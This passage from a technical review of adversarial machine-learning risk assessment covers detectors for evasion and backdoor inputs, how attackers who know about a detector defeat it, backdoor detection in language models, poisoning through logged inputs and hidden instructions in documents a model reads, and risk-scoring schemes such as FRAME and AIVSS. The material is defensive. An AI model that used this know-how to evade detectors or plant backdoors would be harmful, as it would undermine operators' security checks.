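Operators can apply the same kind of format rules to live inputs as to training data. These rules work best when legitimate inputs vary little. For example, a user can type an odd phrase into a free-text box but not into an online form that accepts only one of forty listed occupations.

Range limits do little to protect image classifiers, because an attack image can stay within them. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, rounded the pixels of every attack image to permitted values. On CIFAR-10, the eleven attacks they tried still succeeded between 85% and 100% of the time.

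Some operators can clean an input instead of rejecting it. Correcting the spelling of a message before it reaches the spam filter could turn "fr3e m0ney" back into "free money".

### Inputs unlike the training data

Another check asks whether an input resembles the examples that the model learned from. One version takes the features f(x) that the network computes for the input and compares them with those of the training examples in the class the model has predicted:

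typicality(x) = average over those examples s of exp(−‖f(x) − f(s)‖² / σ²).

A training example with the same features as the input contributes 1 to the average, and a distant one contributes almost nothing. The constant σ sets how quickly the contribution falls with distance. The operator rejects inputs whose typicality is below a threshold.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that this check could detect attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. On CIFAR-10 it failed even then, because 80% of the attack images scored as more typical than the originals. This can happen because an image altered so that the network classifies it as a dog can have very typical dog features.

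The check can also reject legitimate inputs just because they are new. For instance, a spam filter would receive many unfamiliar but legitimate messages in the week of an election.

### Comparing predictions before and after simplifying an input

Many evasion attacks depend on fine detail, so removing detail often changes the model's answer. Feature squeezing, the method of Xu, Evans and Qi, uses this as a warning sign:

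1. Run the model on the original image and record the probability it gives each class.
2. Make simplified copies, for example with fewer colour levels, or with each pixel replaced by the median of its neighbours.
3. Run the model on each copy.
4. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and the original's. The total lies between 0 and 2.
5. Reject the image if the largest total exceeds a threshold, which the operator sets using clean images.

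Suppose the model gives an image a 90% probability of being a dog and 10% of being a cat, but gives a simplified copy 20% and 80%. The score is the sum of the two differences, 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.14, so the operator rejects the image. If the model had given the copy 80% and 20%, the score would have been 0.2.

The researchers aimed for false alarms on about 5% of clean images. Against attackers who didn't know about the check, they got these results:

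| Images | Successful attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98% | 4.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 85% | 4.9% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 86% | 8.3% |

The check is less effective against some attacks than the averages suggest. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 21% of the images made by one of the oldest and simplest attacks. The researchers suspect this is because the attack makes larger changes, which simplification doesn't remove.

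The CIFAR-10 detector's false alarms would be a serious problem for a busy service. If the service received a million images a day and 100 were attacks, the detector would catch about 85 attacks and reject about 49,000 legitimate images. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1.3% reduced detection to 62%.

### Blending an input with others

A backdoor trigger usually has the opposite property: the model's answer stays the same however much the rest of the image changes. STRIP, the method of Gao and colleagues, looks for answers that are suspiciously fixed:

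1. Blend the incoming image with each of N clean images, chosen at random from a set the operator has kept aside.
2. Run the model on every blend.
3. Measure how uncertain the model is about each blend, and take the average.
4. Reject the image if the average is too low.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = (1/N) × Σₙ (−Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ),

where yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives class i for blend n. A blend contributes 0 if the model is certain and 1 if it is evenly split between two classes. In the paper's example, a backdoored model reads any digit with a small square in the corner as a 7. When the researchers blended an ordinary 8 with other digits, the predictions varied widely. With the square added, the model answered 7 every time.

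The operator sets the threshold using only clean images, with no examples of the trigger, so that about 1% of the clean images fall below it. At that setting, STRIP missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in its tests on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. On handwritten digits, it missed none of the images with a heart-shaped trigger and 1.85% of those with the square trigger. It also worked when the trigger was 90% transparent or covered the whole image.

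These tests used triggers that work on any image. Gao and colleagues also built a backdoor whose trigger worked only on images from seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against this second kind of trigger unless the operator already has some triggered images for comparison.

Blending also takes time. For traffic signs, ten blends were enough, but they added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took 4.6. Running the blends in parallel would reduce the delay.

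Input checks suit operators who can't repair a suspect model, and *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) points out that many lack the data or computing power to do so. Later methods described in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) include painting over suspicious regions of an image and comparing how predictions change under common kinds of image damage. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) argues that tests of such defences should also include triggers that vary between inputs.

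*SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors in language models using a technique that many services already run to save time. A small "draft" model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a trigger activates a backdoor in the large model, its predictions change but the draft model's do not, so the share of accepted tokens changes. The method detected several types of backdoor without extra runs of either model. But it needs a clean draft model, and one from the same supplier might contain the same backdoor.

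### Attackers who know about the detector

A detector accepts some inputs and rejects others. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector looks for any input that the model gets wrong, and the detector may reject many of these. An attacker who knows about it searches specifically for wrongly classified inputs that the detector accepts. A test with unaware attackers can show that they seldom find such inputs, but not whether such inputs are rare.

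In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting attack images, taken from seven recent papers. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against a strong attack by someone who did not know the detector was there. Attackers who knew everything about the detector defeated all ten. Five gave no extra protection, three forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes to the image, and two helped only on simple images such as digits. One of the ten, a network trained to recognise attack images, caught 98% of attacks on digits when the attacker did not know about it, but none when the attacker did.

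Keeping the details secret did little to stop attacks. The most resistant detector switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer stayed the same. Attack images of digits prepared against a separately trained copy still worked 90% of the time.

A weak test can make a detector look more secure than it is. When the researchers first tried an attack that took the same detector into account, it still caught 60% of the attack images, and an operator might have concluded that it was fairly good. A better-designed attack then succeeded 98% of the time. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommended testing with the strongest known attacks and reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it rejects 1% of clean inputs.

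Researchers disagreed about how well feature squeezing works. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) concluded that it was ineffective against an attacker who knows about the defense. Xu, Evans and Qi repeated that attack on images of digits against an improved version of the defense, and the attack succeeded 68% of the time. Many of the altered images were badly distorted. When they limited how far each pixel could change, the success rate fell to 1%.

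Whether that limit is realistic depends on the system. A guard beside a passport gate would notice someone with a strange pattern taped over their face. Nobody checks the images sent to a service that processes millions of uploads, so a badly distorted image may work as well as a subtle one.

### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Papers now commonly test detectors against attackers who know a detector is in use, as *GraphRectify* (2026), *USAD* (2026) and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) do. Detectors have improved since 2017, but in some of the most careful tests they still miss most attacks of this kind.

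In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network, the verifier, on attack images designed to fool both it and the original classifier. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns a low probability to the classifier's answer. On CIFAR-10, it caught 39% of attacks made with knowledge of the verifier when set to wrongly reject 5% of clean images, and 21.5% when set to wrongly reject 1%. Simpler detectors did substantially worse when the researchers attacked them directly.

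The verifier had trained on attacks that could change every pixel, but each only slightly. The researchers also tried attacks that limited the total change to the image instead, so a few pixels could change a lot. The table gives the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the verifier, with about 5% false alarms:

| Images | Kind of change used in training | Different kind of change |
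|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 57% | 95% |
| Larger photographs (STL-10) | 51% | 38% |

An operator can't choose which kind of change an attacker will make, so 96% is the safer figure to plan with on CIFAR-10. But the attacker in these experiments had full access to both networks, which few outsiders would have.

### Limits outside the model

Because detectors are unreliable, the system around a model may protect it better than they do. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should start with that system instead of training models to resist attacks, which is expensive and usually makes them less accurate on legitimate inputs.

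They support this with a simple calculation. Suppose a model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks that always succeed, and all errors are equally harmful. A hardened model that stops all these attacks avoids errors on 0.95% of inputs, so it is worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. As Raff and colleagues acknowledge, the result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful. If an error on an attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the hardened model is worth using down to an accuracy of about 86%.

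Operators can also protect a model from outside by making it harder to access. A service can require a credit card or a hardware key, and a bank that recognises customers by voice can accept calls only from registered phones. In China, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government tax office's facial recognition, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office could have required people to register in person and collect a cryptographic key.

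Operators can also write rules about which requests the system will act on, whatever the model predicts. A bank could hold every large transfer to a new account until the customer confirms it by phone. Such a rule helps only if an attacker can't easily get around it, for instance by splitting the transfer into smaller ones.

Query limits hinder attackers who must learn about a model by trial and error. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested detectors that look for signs of this trial and error across a series of queries. Against an earlier detector called Blacklight, two attacks on ImageNet models succeeded 35% and 55% of the time, but needed about 23,000 and 41,000 queries on average. The paper's own detector stopped both completely. An attack designed to evade such detectors succeeded only by adding so much noise that the researchers considered it useless.

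With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, an attack that needs 23,000 queries takes more than three weeks, and the operator may have replaced the model by then. An attacker with 23 accounts needs only a day, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open accounts. It also doesn't stop someone who develops the attack on a similar model and sends only the finished input. Such attacks are less reliable. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge.

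Operators can also return less output. Shapira and colleagues distinguish between full access to the model, numerical scores, final decisions and no feedback. They rule out attacks that need scores if the attacker sees only decisions. Attacks that use only decisions remain possible, including both attacks in the query test. Hiding the output may not be enough either. In one of their examples, a shop uses a model to score product reviews and doesn't show the scores, but a reviewer can estimate them from the order in which the reviews appear.

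Limits on queries and outputs don't work well when customers receive the model itself. The antivirus company Cylance sold its product to home users, so anyone could reverse-engineer it. Researchers found a list that the product used to avoid flagging harmless programs, and they could get malware past it by adding text from that list to the malware. Raff and colleagues consider a more robust model one of the few remedies in such cases.

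Raff and colleagues recommend that experts label a random sample of inputs to find out how common attacks are. If they examine 3,000 inputs and find no attacks, the operator can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of all inputs, provided the experts would have recognised them.

### When logged inputs become training data

Many operators store the inputs a model receives and later train on them. The shop that scores reviews does this, as does an email service that trains its filter on customers' mail. An attacker can then add training examples by submitting inputs, without separate access to the training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from live Twitter conversations without anyone approving the updates, and users taught it to post racist messages.

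Evasion can turn into poisoning. If a spam message gets past the filter and nobody reports it, the service may store it as legitimate mail and train the next model on that wrong label.

The operator can break this loop by keeping every input that fails the inference check out of the training set. Xu, Evans and Qi add that a service can identify the clients who send the attacks it detects and exclude everything else they submit. The same check then protects both training and inference, but it protects less than two independent checks would. If two independent checks each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both. If the operator runs the same check twice, an input that passes the first time will pass again, so 10% still get past.

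It usually makes sense to set a stricter threshold for training than for predictions, because rejecting a legitimate input at inference leaves a user without an answer, while leaving it out of the training set does very little harm. The shop could score and publish a slightly odd review without training on it.

Some checks can detect the use of a backdoor but not the poisoning that first creates it. STRIP recognises a trigger by its effect on a model that already has the backdoor, so it can't detect the first poisoned examples, which arrive while the model is still clean. Once the model has learned the backdoor and STRIP catches someone using the trigger, staff can search for earlier inputs that contain it and remove them before retraining, provided the operator has kept a log of inputs.

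## Combining the factors into a risk score

An organisation that has judged each factor separately still has to decide which attacks to deal with first. Shapira and colleagues designed *FRAME* for this purpose. The owner of a system fills in a questionnaire, and automated steps turn the answers into a ranked list of attacks, each with a risk score from 0 to 10. The owner needs to know the system well but doesn't have to be an expert in adversarial machine learning.

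### The questionnaire

The questionnaire has 33 questions. Four are about the system's characteristics, such as the kind of model and data it uses. Eleven are about how severe the harm would be if an attack had a certain effect, such as exposing the training data. The other 18 cover the feasibility factors. The owner fills in a separate questionnaire for each threat actor.

The owner answers six questions about the system. Two are about how easy it would be for the threat actor to compromise the training data and the labels, rated from very easy to very hard. Two more are about the level of validation the owner performs on training data and on live inputs. The owner also reports how often they retrain the model, choosing from five answers that range from always to very rarely, and whether they retrain from scratch or fine-tune.

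The remaining twelve factors cover:

- what the threat actor knows about the training data, similar data and the model's design
- what feedback the model gives during training and in service
- whether the threat actor can deliver inputs digitally or physically
- whether the threat actor can tamper with the weights
- whether the threat actor can observe running time or energy use, during training and in service
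- whether the owner designs the model's features by hand, and whether the owner tests new models on live traffic.

ChatGPT rewrites the general questions to suit the system. For an online shop that scores product reviews, the question about labels becomes how easily the threat actor can influence them, for instance by giving feedback on whether reviews are helpful.

### From answers to a score

*FRAME* converts each answer to a number between 0 and 1, where a higher number makes the attack easier. It then looks up each attack in a table, prepared with the help of specialists, that lists the factors the attack needs. The table covers nearly 80 attacks, many of them variants that differ only in what the attacker knows or what feedback the attacker gets. For an attack a, the calculation is:

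F(a) = the product of the scores of all the factors that a needs

N(a) = (log(F(a) + ε) − min) / (max − min)

L(a) = N(a) × success rate

S(a) = 10 × L(a) × I(a), up to a maximum of 10.

- F(a) is the raw feasibility. One factor with a score of 0 makes it 0.
- N(a) is the feasibility on a new scale. Here, min and max are the lowest and highest values of log(F + ε) among all the attacks on the list, so N always runs from 0 to 1. The constant ε is a small number that avoids taking the logarithm of 0.
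- L(a) is the likelihood that the attack succeeds.
- I(a) is the impact, based on the owner's answers about harm.

*FRAME* does the first three steps separately for the digital and physical versions of an attack, then combines the two likelihoods as if the attempts were independent. If the likelihoods are 0.5 for the digital version and 0.2 for the physical one, the combined likelihood is 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6.

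The success rates come from papers published since 2010 in selected conferences and journals. ChatGPT-4o read the papers and recorded each attack's setting and results. The researchers checked 50 of these records by hand and rated them 80% accurate on average. If the collection contains results that match both the attack and the system exactly, *FRAME* uses only those. Otherwise it relaxes the criteria step by step and takes a weighted average that favours closer matches. For example, if the closer matches average 90% and have twice the weight of looser ones that average 60%, the estimate is 80%. More than half of the papers concern computer vision, so owners of other kinds of system will probably depend more on loose matches.

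Two further rules set an attack's score to 0 when the attacker lacks something the attack needs. Attacks that need the model's numerical scores get a 0 if the model never reveals them. White-box attacks get a 0 unless the attacker has complete knowledge of the model or full access to its workings.

The formula for impact appears to contain a mistake. As printed, it is

I(a) = the product of (1 − severity) over all the harms that a causes.

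An attack with two harms of severity 0.8 and 0.5 would then have an impact of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and making either harm worse would lower the impact. But the accompanying text describes an impact that rises with the number and severity of the harms. The researchers probably meant 1 minus this product, which gives 0.9.

### A worked example

Suppose a spammer with several accounts wants to poison an email company's spam filter. The company takes some of its labels from customers and some from staff, does basic validation, retrains often and fine-tunes the old model. These illustrative scores describe the spammer's position:

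| Factor | Score |
|---|---|
| Control of training data | 0.8 |
| Control of labels | 0.4 |
| Training-data validation | 0.5 |
| Retraining frequency | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 |

Every other factor scores 1. An attack that needs control of the labels has a feasibility of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.12. A clean-label attack doesn't need that control, so the second factor (0.4) drops out and the feasibility is 0.30.

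To put these figures on the new scale, suppose that the least and most feasible attacks on the list are both evasion attacks, with feasibilities of 0.01 and 0.5, and that ε is small enough to ignore. For the last row of the next table, suppose also that in published tests the attack with labels succeeds 90% of the time and the clean-label attack 60%, and that both have an impact of 0.7. The last two columns show what happens if the company tightens its validation, lowering that factor's score from 0.5 to 0.25.

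| | Needs labels | Clean-label | Needs labels, stricter validation | Clean-label, stricter validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility (F) | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| On the new scale (N) | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Risk score (S) | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Stricter validation halves the feasibility of both attacks, because both have to get past the same check and *FRAME* has only one score for it. Real filters don't stop both attacks equally. The spectral method, for instance, removed backdoors with wrong labels much more reliably than clean-label ones. If an owner installed it, the clean-label score would fall further than it should.

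The logarithm also changes the ranking. If the feasibilities were real probabilities, the attack with labels would succeed 0.12 × 0.9 = 11% of the time and the clean-label attack 18%. *FRAME* instead ranks the attack with labels first, because the logarithm shrinks the difference in feasibility but not the difference in success rate.

Shapira and colleagues use the logarithm to stop very high values from dominating the result. This is reasonable, because an answer such as "easy" is not a measured probability, and multiplying many rough numbers can produce enormous differences. But the logarithm also moves the ranking partway back towards published success rates, which are a poor guide to how feasible an attack is.

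### Results on six systems

The researchers tried *FRAME* on six deployed systems. People who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire. After seeing the results, they said whether they agreed that the top-ranked attacks were the most serious. Three specialists in adversarial machine learning then discussed each case and rated the ranking's accuracy out of 10.

| System | Threat actor | Top attack and its score | Highest-ranked poisoning attack in the top five | Specialists' rating |
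|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring product reviews | Someone posing as a buyer | Evasion, 5.984 | None | 9 |
| Detecting malicious email | An outside sender | Evasion, 7.48 | None | 9 |
| Directing traffic in a mobile network | Malicious devices | Clean-label backdoor, 7.0 | First, 7.0 | 10 |
| Ranking product photographs | A seller | Evasion, 7.48 | Third, 4.694 | 8 |
| Aiming a satellite's beams | Hijacked devices | Evasion, 7.389 | Second, 6.41 | 10 |
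| Ranking products in search results | A seller | Evasion, 5.984 | Third, 3.655 | 8 |

The average rating was 9 out of 10, and the owners agreed with the rankings. The specialists rated some individual entries lower. For the product search, *FRAME* had ranked an attack that reconstructs training data fifth, but the specialists gave its relevance an average of 2 out of 10.

For the review-scoring system, the top five were two evasion attacks, two attacks that slow the model down and one that copies it. None was poisoning, even though the threat actor writes reviews, which the shop might later use for training. The researchers kept the owners' answers confidential, so outsiders can't work out which factor made poisoning score so low.

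Poisoning attacks took six of the thirty places in the six systems' top-five lists, and all six were clean-label. The method favours clean-label attacks because their scores leave out a factor, which can only raise the product. A clean-label attacker may need more poisoned data or more knowledge of the model, but much of that disadvantage can affect the score only through the published success rates.

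These ratings are weak evidence that the rankings are right. The raters saw *FRAME*'s answers before giving their own, and people easily agree with a plausible list. The researchers did not compare *FRAME* with a simpler method, such as always putting evasion first, which would have picked the right type of top attack in five of the six cases. They also did not check the rankings against attacks that later took place. It would have been more informative to have the specialists rank the attacks without seeing *FRAME*'s rankings, then measure how closely the two lists agreed.

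### Scores that depend on the other attacks

The most feasible attack on any list gets N = 1, even if it is very hard, and the least feasible gets 0, so scores from two assessments are not directly comparable. In the weld factory, an outsider's most feasible attack gets the same N as the contractor's, although the contractor has far better access.

The published scores show signs of this effect. The same type of evasion attack scored highest for five systems, with 7.48 for two of them, 5.984 for another two and 7.389 for the fifth. Since 5.984 is exactly 80% of 7.48, the simplest explanation is that, for the first four systems, this attack was the most feasible one on the list and had the same estimated success rate, 74.8%. Only the impact would then differ, at 1 for two systems and 0.8 for the other two. If so, how hard the attack was on each of the four made no difference to the top score.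 These figures also suggest that the researchers calculated impact as their text describes, not with the formula they printed.

Defending against one attack can also raise the score of another. In the spam filter example, suppose the company makes evasion harder, so that no evasion attack has a feasibility above 0.3. The clean-label poisoning attack becomes the most feasible on the list, and its N rises from 0.87 to 1, although the filter is no easier to poison than before. An owner who tracked this score over time would think the danger had grown.

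The researchers describe the constant ε only as small, so its exact value is an arbitrary choice, but it also affects how much feasibility counts in the final ranking. If any attack on the list has a feasibility of 0, the bottom of the scale is log(ε). With ε = 0.001, the two poisoning attacks in the first half of the worked example would get about 0.77 and 0.92. With ε = 0.000001, they would get about 0.89 and 0.96.

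An owner can avoid these problems by looking at the raw feasibility F as well as the success rate. F doesn't depend on the other attacks, so the owner can use it to check whether a system has become harder to poison since the last assessment.

### What multiplication assumes

Multiplying the scores treats the factors as independent, which they often aren't. Someone who opens an account with the email company can both add messages and report them as spam. If the only obstacle is a check on new accounts that lets 80% of them through, the chance of getting both kinds of access is 80%, but scoring each factor 0.8 and multiplying gives 64%.

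Attacks with many factors also get lower scores because they have more numbers to multiply. If every factor scores 0.8, an attack that needs three has a feasibility of 0.51, and one that needs eight has 0.17. Some of this difference is justified, because a backdoor attacker has to get past more obstacles than an evasion attacker. But the score also depends on how finely the table divides the obstacles, so splitting one question into two would lower an attack's score even though the system hasn't changed.

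Retraining frequency is hard to fit into a single number. In the worked example, frequent retraining counts as an advantage for the attacker, but it also speeds up the operator's recovery. A score that only rises or only falls with retraining frequency leaves out one of these effects. The questionnaire also has no question about the data window, which determines how much poisoned data a patient attacker can build up.

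The choice between fine-tuning and retraining from scratch raises a similar problem. Retraining from scratch removes a backdoor only if the training data no longer contains the poison. If an assessor scored retraining from scratch as 0, multiplying the factors would give a risk score of 0 to every poisoning attack that depends on this factor, including attacks that work. Assessors should reserve 0 for things the threat actor cannot do.

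The questions about training data and labels cover how easily a threat actor can get access, but not how much access they have. A spammer with one account and another with ten thousand could both find it very easy to add messages, but only the second could supply the hundreds of examples that many backdoors need. The specialists found a similar gap for evasion and suggested adding a question about the number of queries, because monitoring may expose an attack that needs very many queries.

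### Adding a defence to the score

Shapira and colleagues also show how an owner could update the scores after introducing a defence. Their example is adversarial retraining, in which the model is trained on attack inputs so that it learns to resist them. They multiply the old risk score by the published success rate of attacks against models trained this way. For the review-scoring system this rate was 30%, so the top evasion attack's score fell from 5.984 to 1.795, below the scores of the attacks that slow down or copy the model.

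This counts the success rate twice, because the old score already includes the rate without the defence. If the defence reduces an attack's success rate from 75% to 30%, the attack should keep 40% of its old score, but the formula leaves it only 30%. The new rate should replace the old one in the score. With that correction, the evasion attack's score would probably still have dropped below the others, to about 2.4.

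### NIST's list of capabilities

NIST's 2025 taxonomy is simpler. It links each type of attack to the capabilities it requires but gives no scores. An assessor can use it to rule attacks out. For example, a threat actor who can't change the training data can't carry out data poisoning. But the assessor can't use it to rank the attacks that remain. NIST also doesn't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the application.

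*FRAME* has close counterparts to five of the six attacker capabilities that NIST lists for predictive models. It has no factor for the sixth, control of the source code, which an attacker can gain through an open-source library that the developer uses. An assessor who relied on *FRAME* alone could therefore overlook a malicious library.

The taxonomy has a separate list of four attacker capabilities for generative models. Three are familiar: control of the training data, control of the model, and query access. The fourth, "resource control", is the ability to change documents or web pages that the model reads while it is working. An attacker can hide instructions in them without an account on the service.

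NIST's list of capabilities describes what an attacker can do, while much of *FRAME*'s questionnaire concerns how the owner runs the system. Of the six factors in this reference, only control of training data and control of labels are on NIST's list. Two companies that both accept data from the public would look the same by that list, even if one validated the data and retrained from scratch and the other did neither.

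### Scoring controls from evidence

A questionnaire depends on the owner's judgement, so two people may answer it differently for the same system. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) aims to reduce this problem by scoring things an auditor can inspect, such as configuration files, scan reports and access settings. An assessor gives each of 62 controls a score from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest) according to written criteria.

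The scheme then uses MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, to look up which defences apply to each technique. Some defences are "core", meaning that nothing else can replace them, and the rest are optional. Each defence gets a strength from 0 to 3 based on its controls, and fixed rules turn these strengths into a feasibility level:

| Feasibility level | Condition |
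|---|---|
| 3 (highest) | At least one core defence has strength 0 |
| 2 | No core defence is at 0, but one is at 1 or an optional defence is at 0 |
| 1 | All core defences are at 2 or more, but one is at 2 or an optional defence is at 1 |
| 0 (lowest) | All core defences are at 3 and all optional ones at 2 or more |

If two conditions hold, the higher level applies. Suppose a poisoning technique has two core defences, with strengths 3 and 2, and an optional one with strength 1. The technique's feasibility is 1. If the second core defence were missing, the feasibility would rise to 3, however strong the other two were.

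This method is stricter than *FRAME*, where a strong defence can partly make up for a weak one. It suits defences that each block a different route of attack, but it is too pessimistic when the attacker has to get past all of them in turn. For example, an outsider who can't reach the weld factory's closed network gains nothing from a missing check further along the pipeline.

Huang, Halak and Kang used a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to prove that strengthening a control never raises any technique's feasibility level. *FRAME*'s rescaled scores lack this property, as the spam filter example shows. But the proof shows only that the rules are consistent, not that a technique rated 3 is easier in practice than one rated 1. The property also makes sense only for controls where more is always better, and more frequent retraining isn't always better.

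The researchers applied the scheme to five open-source AI projects, then raised the same set of controls to the maximum in each project and scored the projects again. In KServe, software for running models as a service, the number of techniques at level 0 rose from 2 to 9. The worst-case risk didn't change, because KServe still lacked a core defence against some techniques, and that defence wasn't in the set. The researchers gave every technique the same impact because they couldn't tell from public code how people would use the software. They state that feasibility in their scheme is not a probability.

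They compare their scheme with several earlier ones. One combines weights chosen by experts with a graph of the routes an attacker could take. It can represent a long chain of steps, but its results depend on who chose the weights. Another reduces feasibility to yes-or-no conditions, which are easier to apply but don't distinguish an easy attack from one that is barely possible.

### Likelihood times impact

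Other schemes from 2026 still use the traditional method of multiplying likelihood by impact. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) rates both from 1 to 5. Attacks that need significant resources and have no public tools, such as tampering with a model's weights, get a likelihood of 1. Attacks that almost anyone can carry out with automated tools get a 5. A product of 5 or less counts as low risk, and 20 or more as critical.

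With these numbers, an attack with a likelihood of 1 is at most low risk, because even the highest impact gives 1 × 5 = 5. That may be fair for an outsider, but an employee who can already edit the weights needs no special tools. A feasibility assessment should show this difference, but it can't if likelihood depends on the type of attack and not on the threat actor.

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, starts from the attacker's goal and considers the different ways to reach it. It scores each risk by the most plausible path alone. This keeps the assessment manageable and avoids having to add up overlapping paths, but it can underestimate the risk to a system with many weak points. If an attacker has five independent paths, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 67%.

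### A score for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, has a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 starts from a software flaw's CVSS score, which runs from 0 to 10, and adds to it according to how much the agent could worsen the consequences:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (A / 10) × T) × M.

- A is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include whether the agent can act without human approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it remembers things between sessions.
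- T depends on whether attackers have a working method. It is 1 if they are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a method and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical.
- M is 1 with weak or no protection, 0.83 with partial protection and 0.67 with strong protection.

Suppose a flaw has a CVSS score of 6, someone has published a way to exploit it, and the agent's factors add up to 5. The score rises to 6 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 7.94. Strong protection brings it down to 5.3.

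In OWASP's scoring, protection can never reduce the score by more than a third, because OWASP considers agents too unpredictable for any defence to remove the risk entirely. It calls this limit of 0.67 provisional. *FRAME* removes an attack from the ranking if the attacker is denied any one essential factor. That is right if the barrier is real, but if the assessor is mistaken about it, the ranking could dangerously omit an attack that is possible.

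None of AIVSS's ten factors concerns training data, labels or retraining. Two otherwise identical agents would get the same value of A even if one was trained on unchecked public data and the other only on verified data. AIVSS can therefore show how much damage a compromised agent could do, but an assessor needs something else to judge how easily someone could poison its model.

OWASP also warns against giving much weight to the decimals in its scores. The scores rank flaws, but going from 5 to 6 isn't the same increase in danger as going from 9 to 10. OWASP advises users not to average the scores, and to treat flaws in the same broad band, such as "high" or "critical", as equally urgent.

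The same caution makes sense for *FRAME* because its inputs are rough answers and success rates borrowed from other systems. In the review-scoring case, the top two attacks, both evasion attacks, scored 5.984 and 5.593, and a slightly different answer to one question could probably have swapped them. The third attack scored 2.849, so the owner has better grounds for dealing with the top two before the rest.

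## How exposed deployed systems are

A method like *FRAME* assesses one system at a time, so it can't show how many companies leave their training data open or allow unlimited queries. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work on AI systems about these practices in an anonymous questionnaire between April and July 2023. Participants with several projects answered for one of them.

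### What outsiders can reach

Training data was closed to outsiders in 71.6% of cases and public in 6.6%. A backdoor attacker also has to get the trigger to the finished model. Only 4.7% of participants, about 13 people, gave outsiders access to both the training data and the live inputs.

Evasion was possible far more often. In 34.6% of cases an outsider could submit inputs but had no access to the model, and submitting inputs is enough for many evasion attacks. In another 4.1% the outsider could also get the model. This fits the *FRAME* case studies, where evasion was the top threat for five of the six systems.

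Participants tended to either limit queries very strictly or not limit them at all. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, about the same share allowed any number, and only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000. Eight of the eleven published evasion attacks the researchers used for comparison needed 100 to 1,000 queries. These attacks would fail against the systems with strict limits, but systems without limits allow far more queries than the attacks need.

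Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned models made by someone else, so they could inherit a backdoor from a supplier even if their own data was closed. Only 24.3% said they used no outside models, and 88.8% used open-source code.

Participants who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders significantly less access. The researchers suggest that access may depend on the business model or the application. For example, a translation service has to accept text from strangers, however careful its engineers are.

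### Closed data from public sources

The 71.6% figure refers to the finished training set. A company can keep outsiders from changing its stored data but still build that data from web pages or pictures that outsiders made. Any poison is then already in the material when the company copies it.

Many of the participants with closed training data were in this position:

| Share of the training data from public sources | Participants with closed training data |
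|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| 1% to 5% | 6.6% |
| 5% to 10% | 9.1% |
| 10% to 15% | 4.1% |
| 25% to 50% | 5.0% |
| 50% to 75% | 7.4% |
| More than 75% | 10.0% |

The rows with some public data add up to about 42% of this group, or 30% of everyone in the survey. That 30% is more than four times the 6.6% whose training data was itself public, so an assessor who checks only who can write to the database will miss most of the exposure.

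The risk of using public data depends on the source. The survey's public category includes both comment threads, which almost anyone can add to, and published government statistics, which very few people can alter. Companies with more AI experience used somewhat less public data, though the correlation was weak (−0.24).

### Poison rates in papers and in practice

To compare research with practice, Grosse and colleagues used an existing review of poisoning papers, most of them about images. In 13 of the 16 papers on attacks that reduce accuracy, the attacker poisoned 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker poisoned more. In 20 of the 32 backdoor papers, the attacker poisoned 10% to 30%, and in the other 12 the attacker poisoned less.

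The researchers estimate that fewer than 10.7% of participants took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources. Another 20.4% took less than 10%, and 30.3% took none. At about half of the companies, therefore, an attacker who controlled every public example would still control less than the 10% of the data that most of the papers assumed.

No attacker controls every public example, so the real gap is wider. Suppose a company takes 5% of its 100,000 training examples from the web, and an attacker wrote one in twenty of those. The training set then contains 250 poisoned examples, a poison rate of 0.25%.

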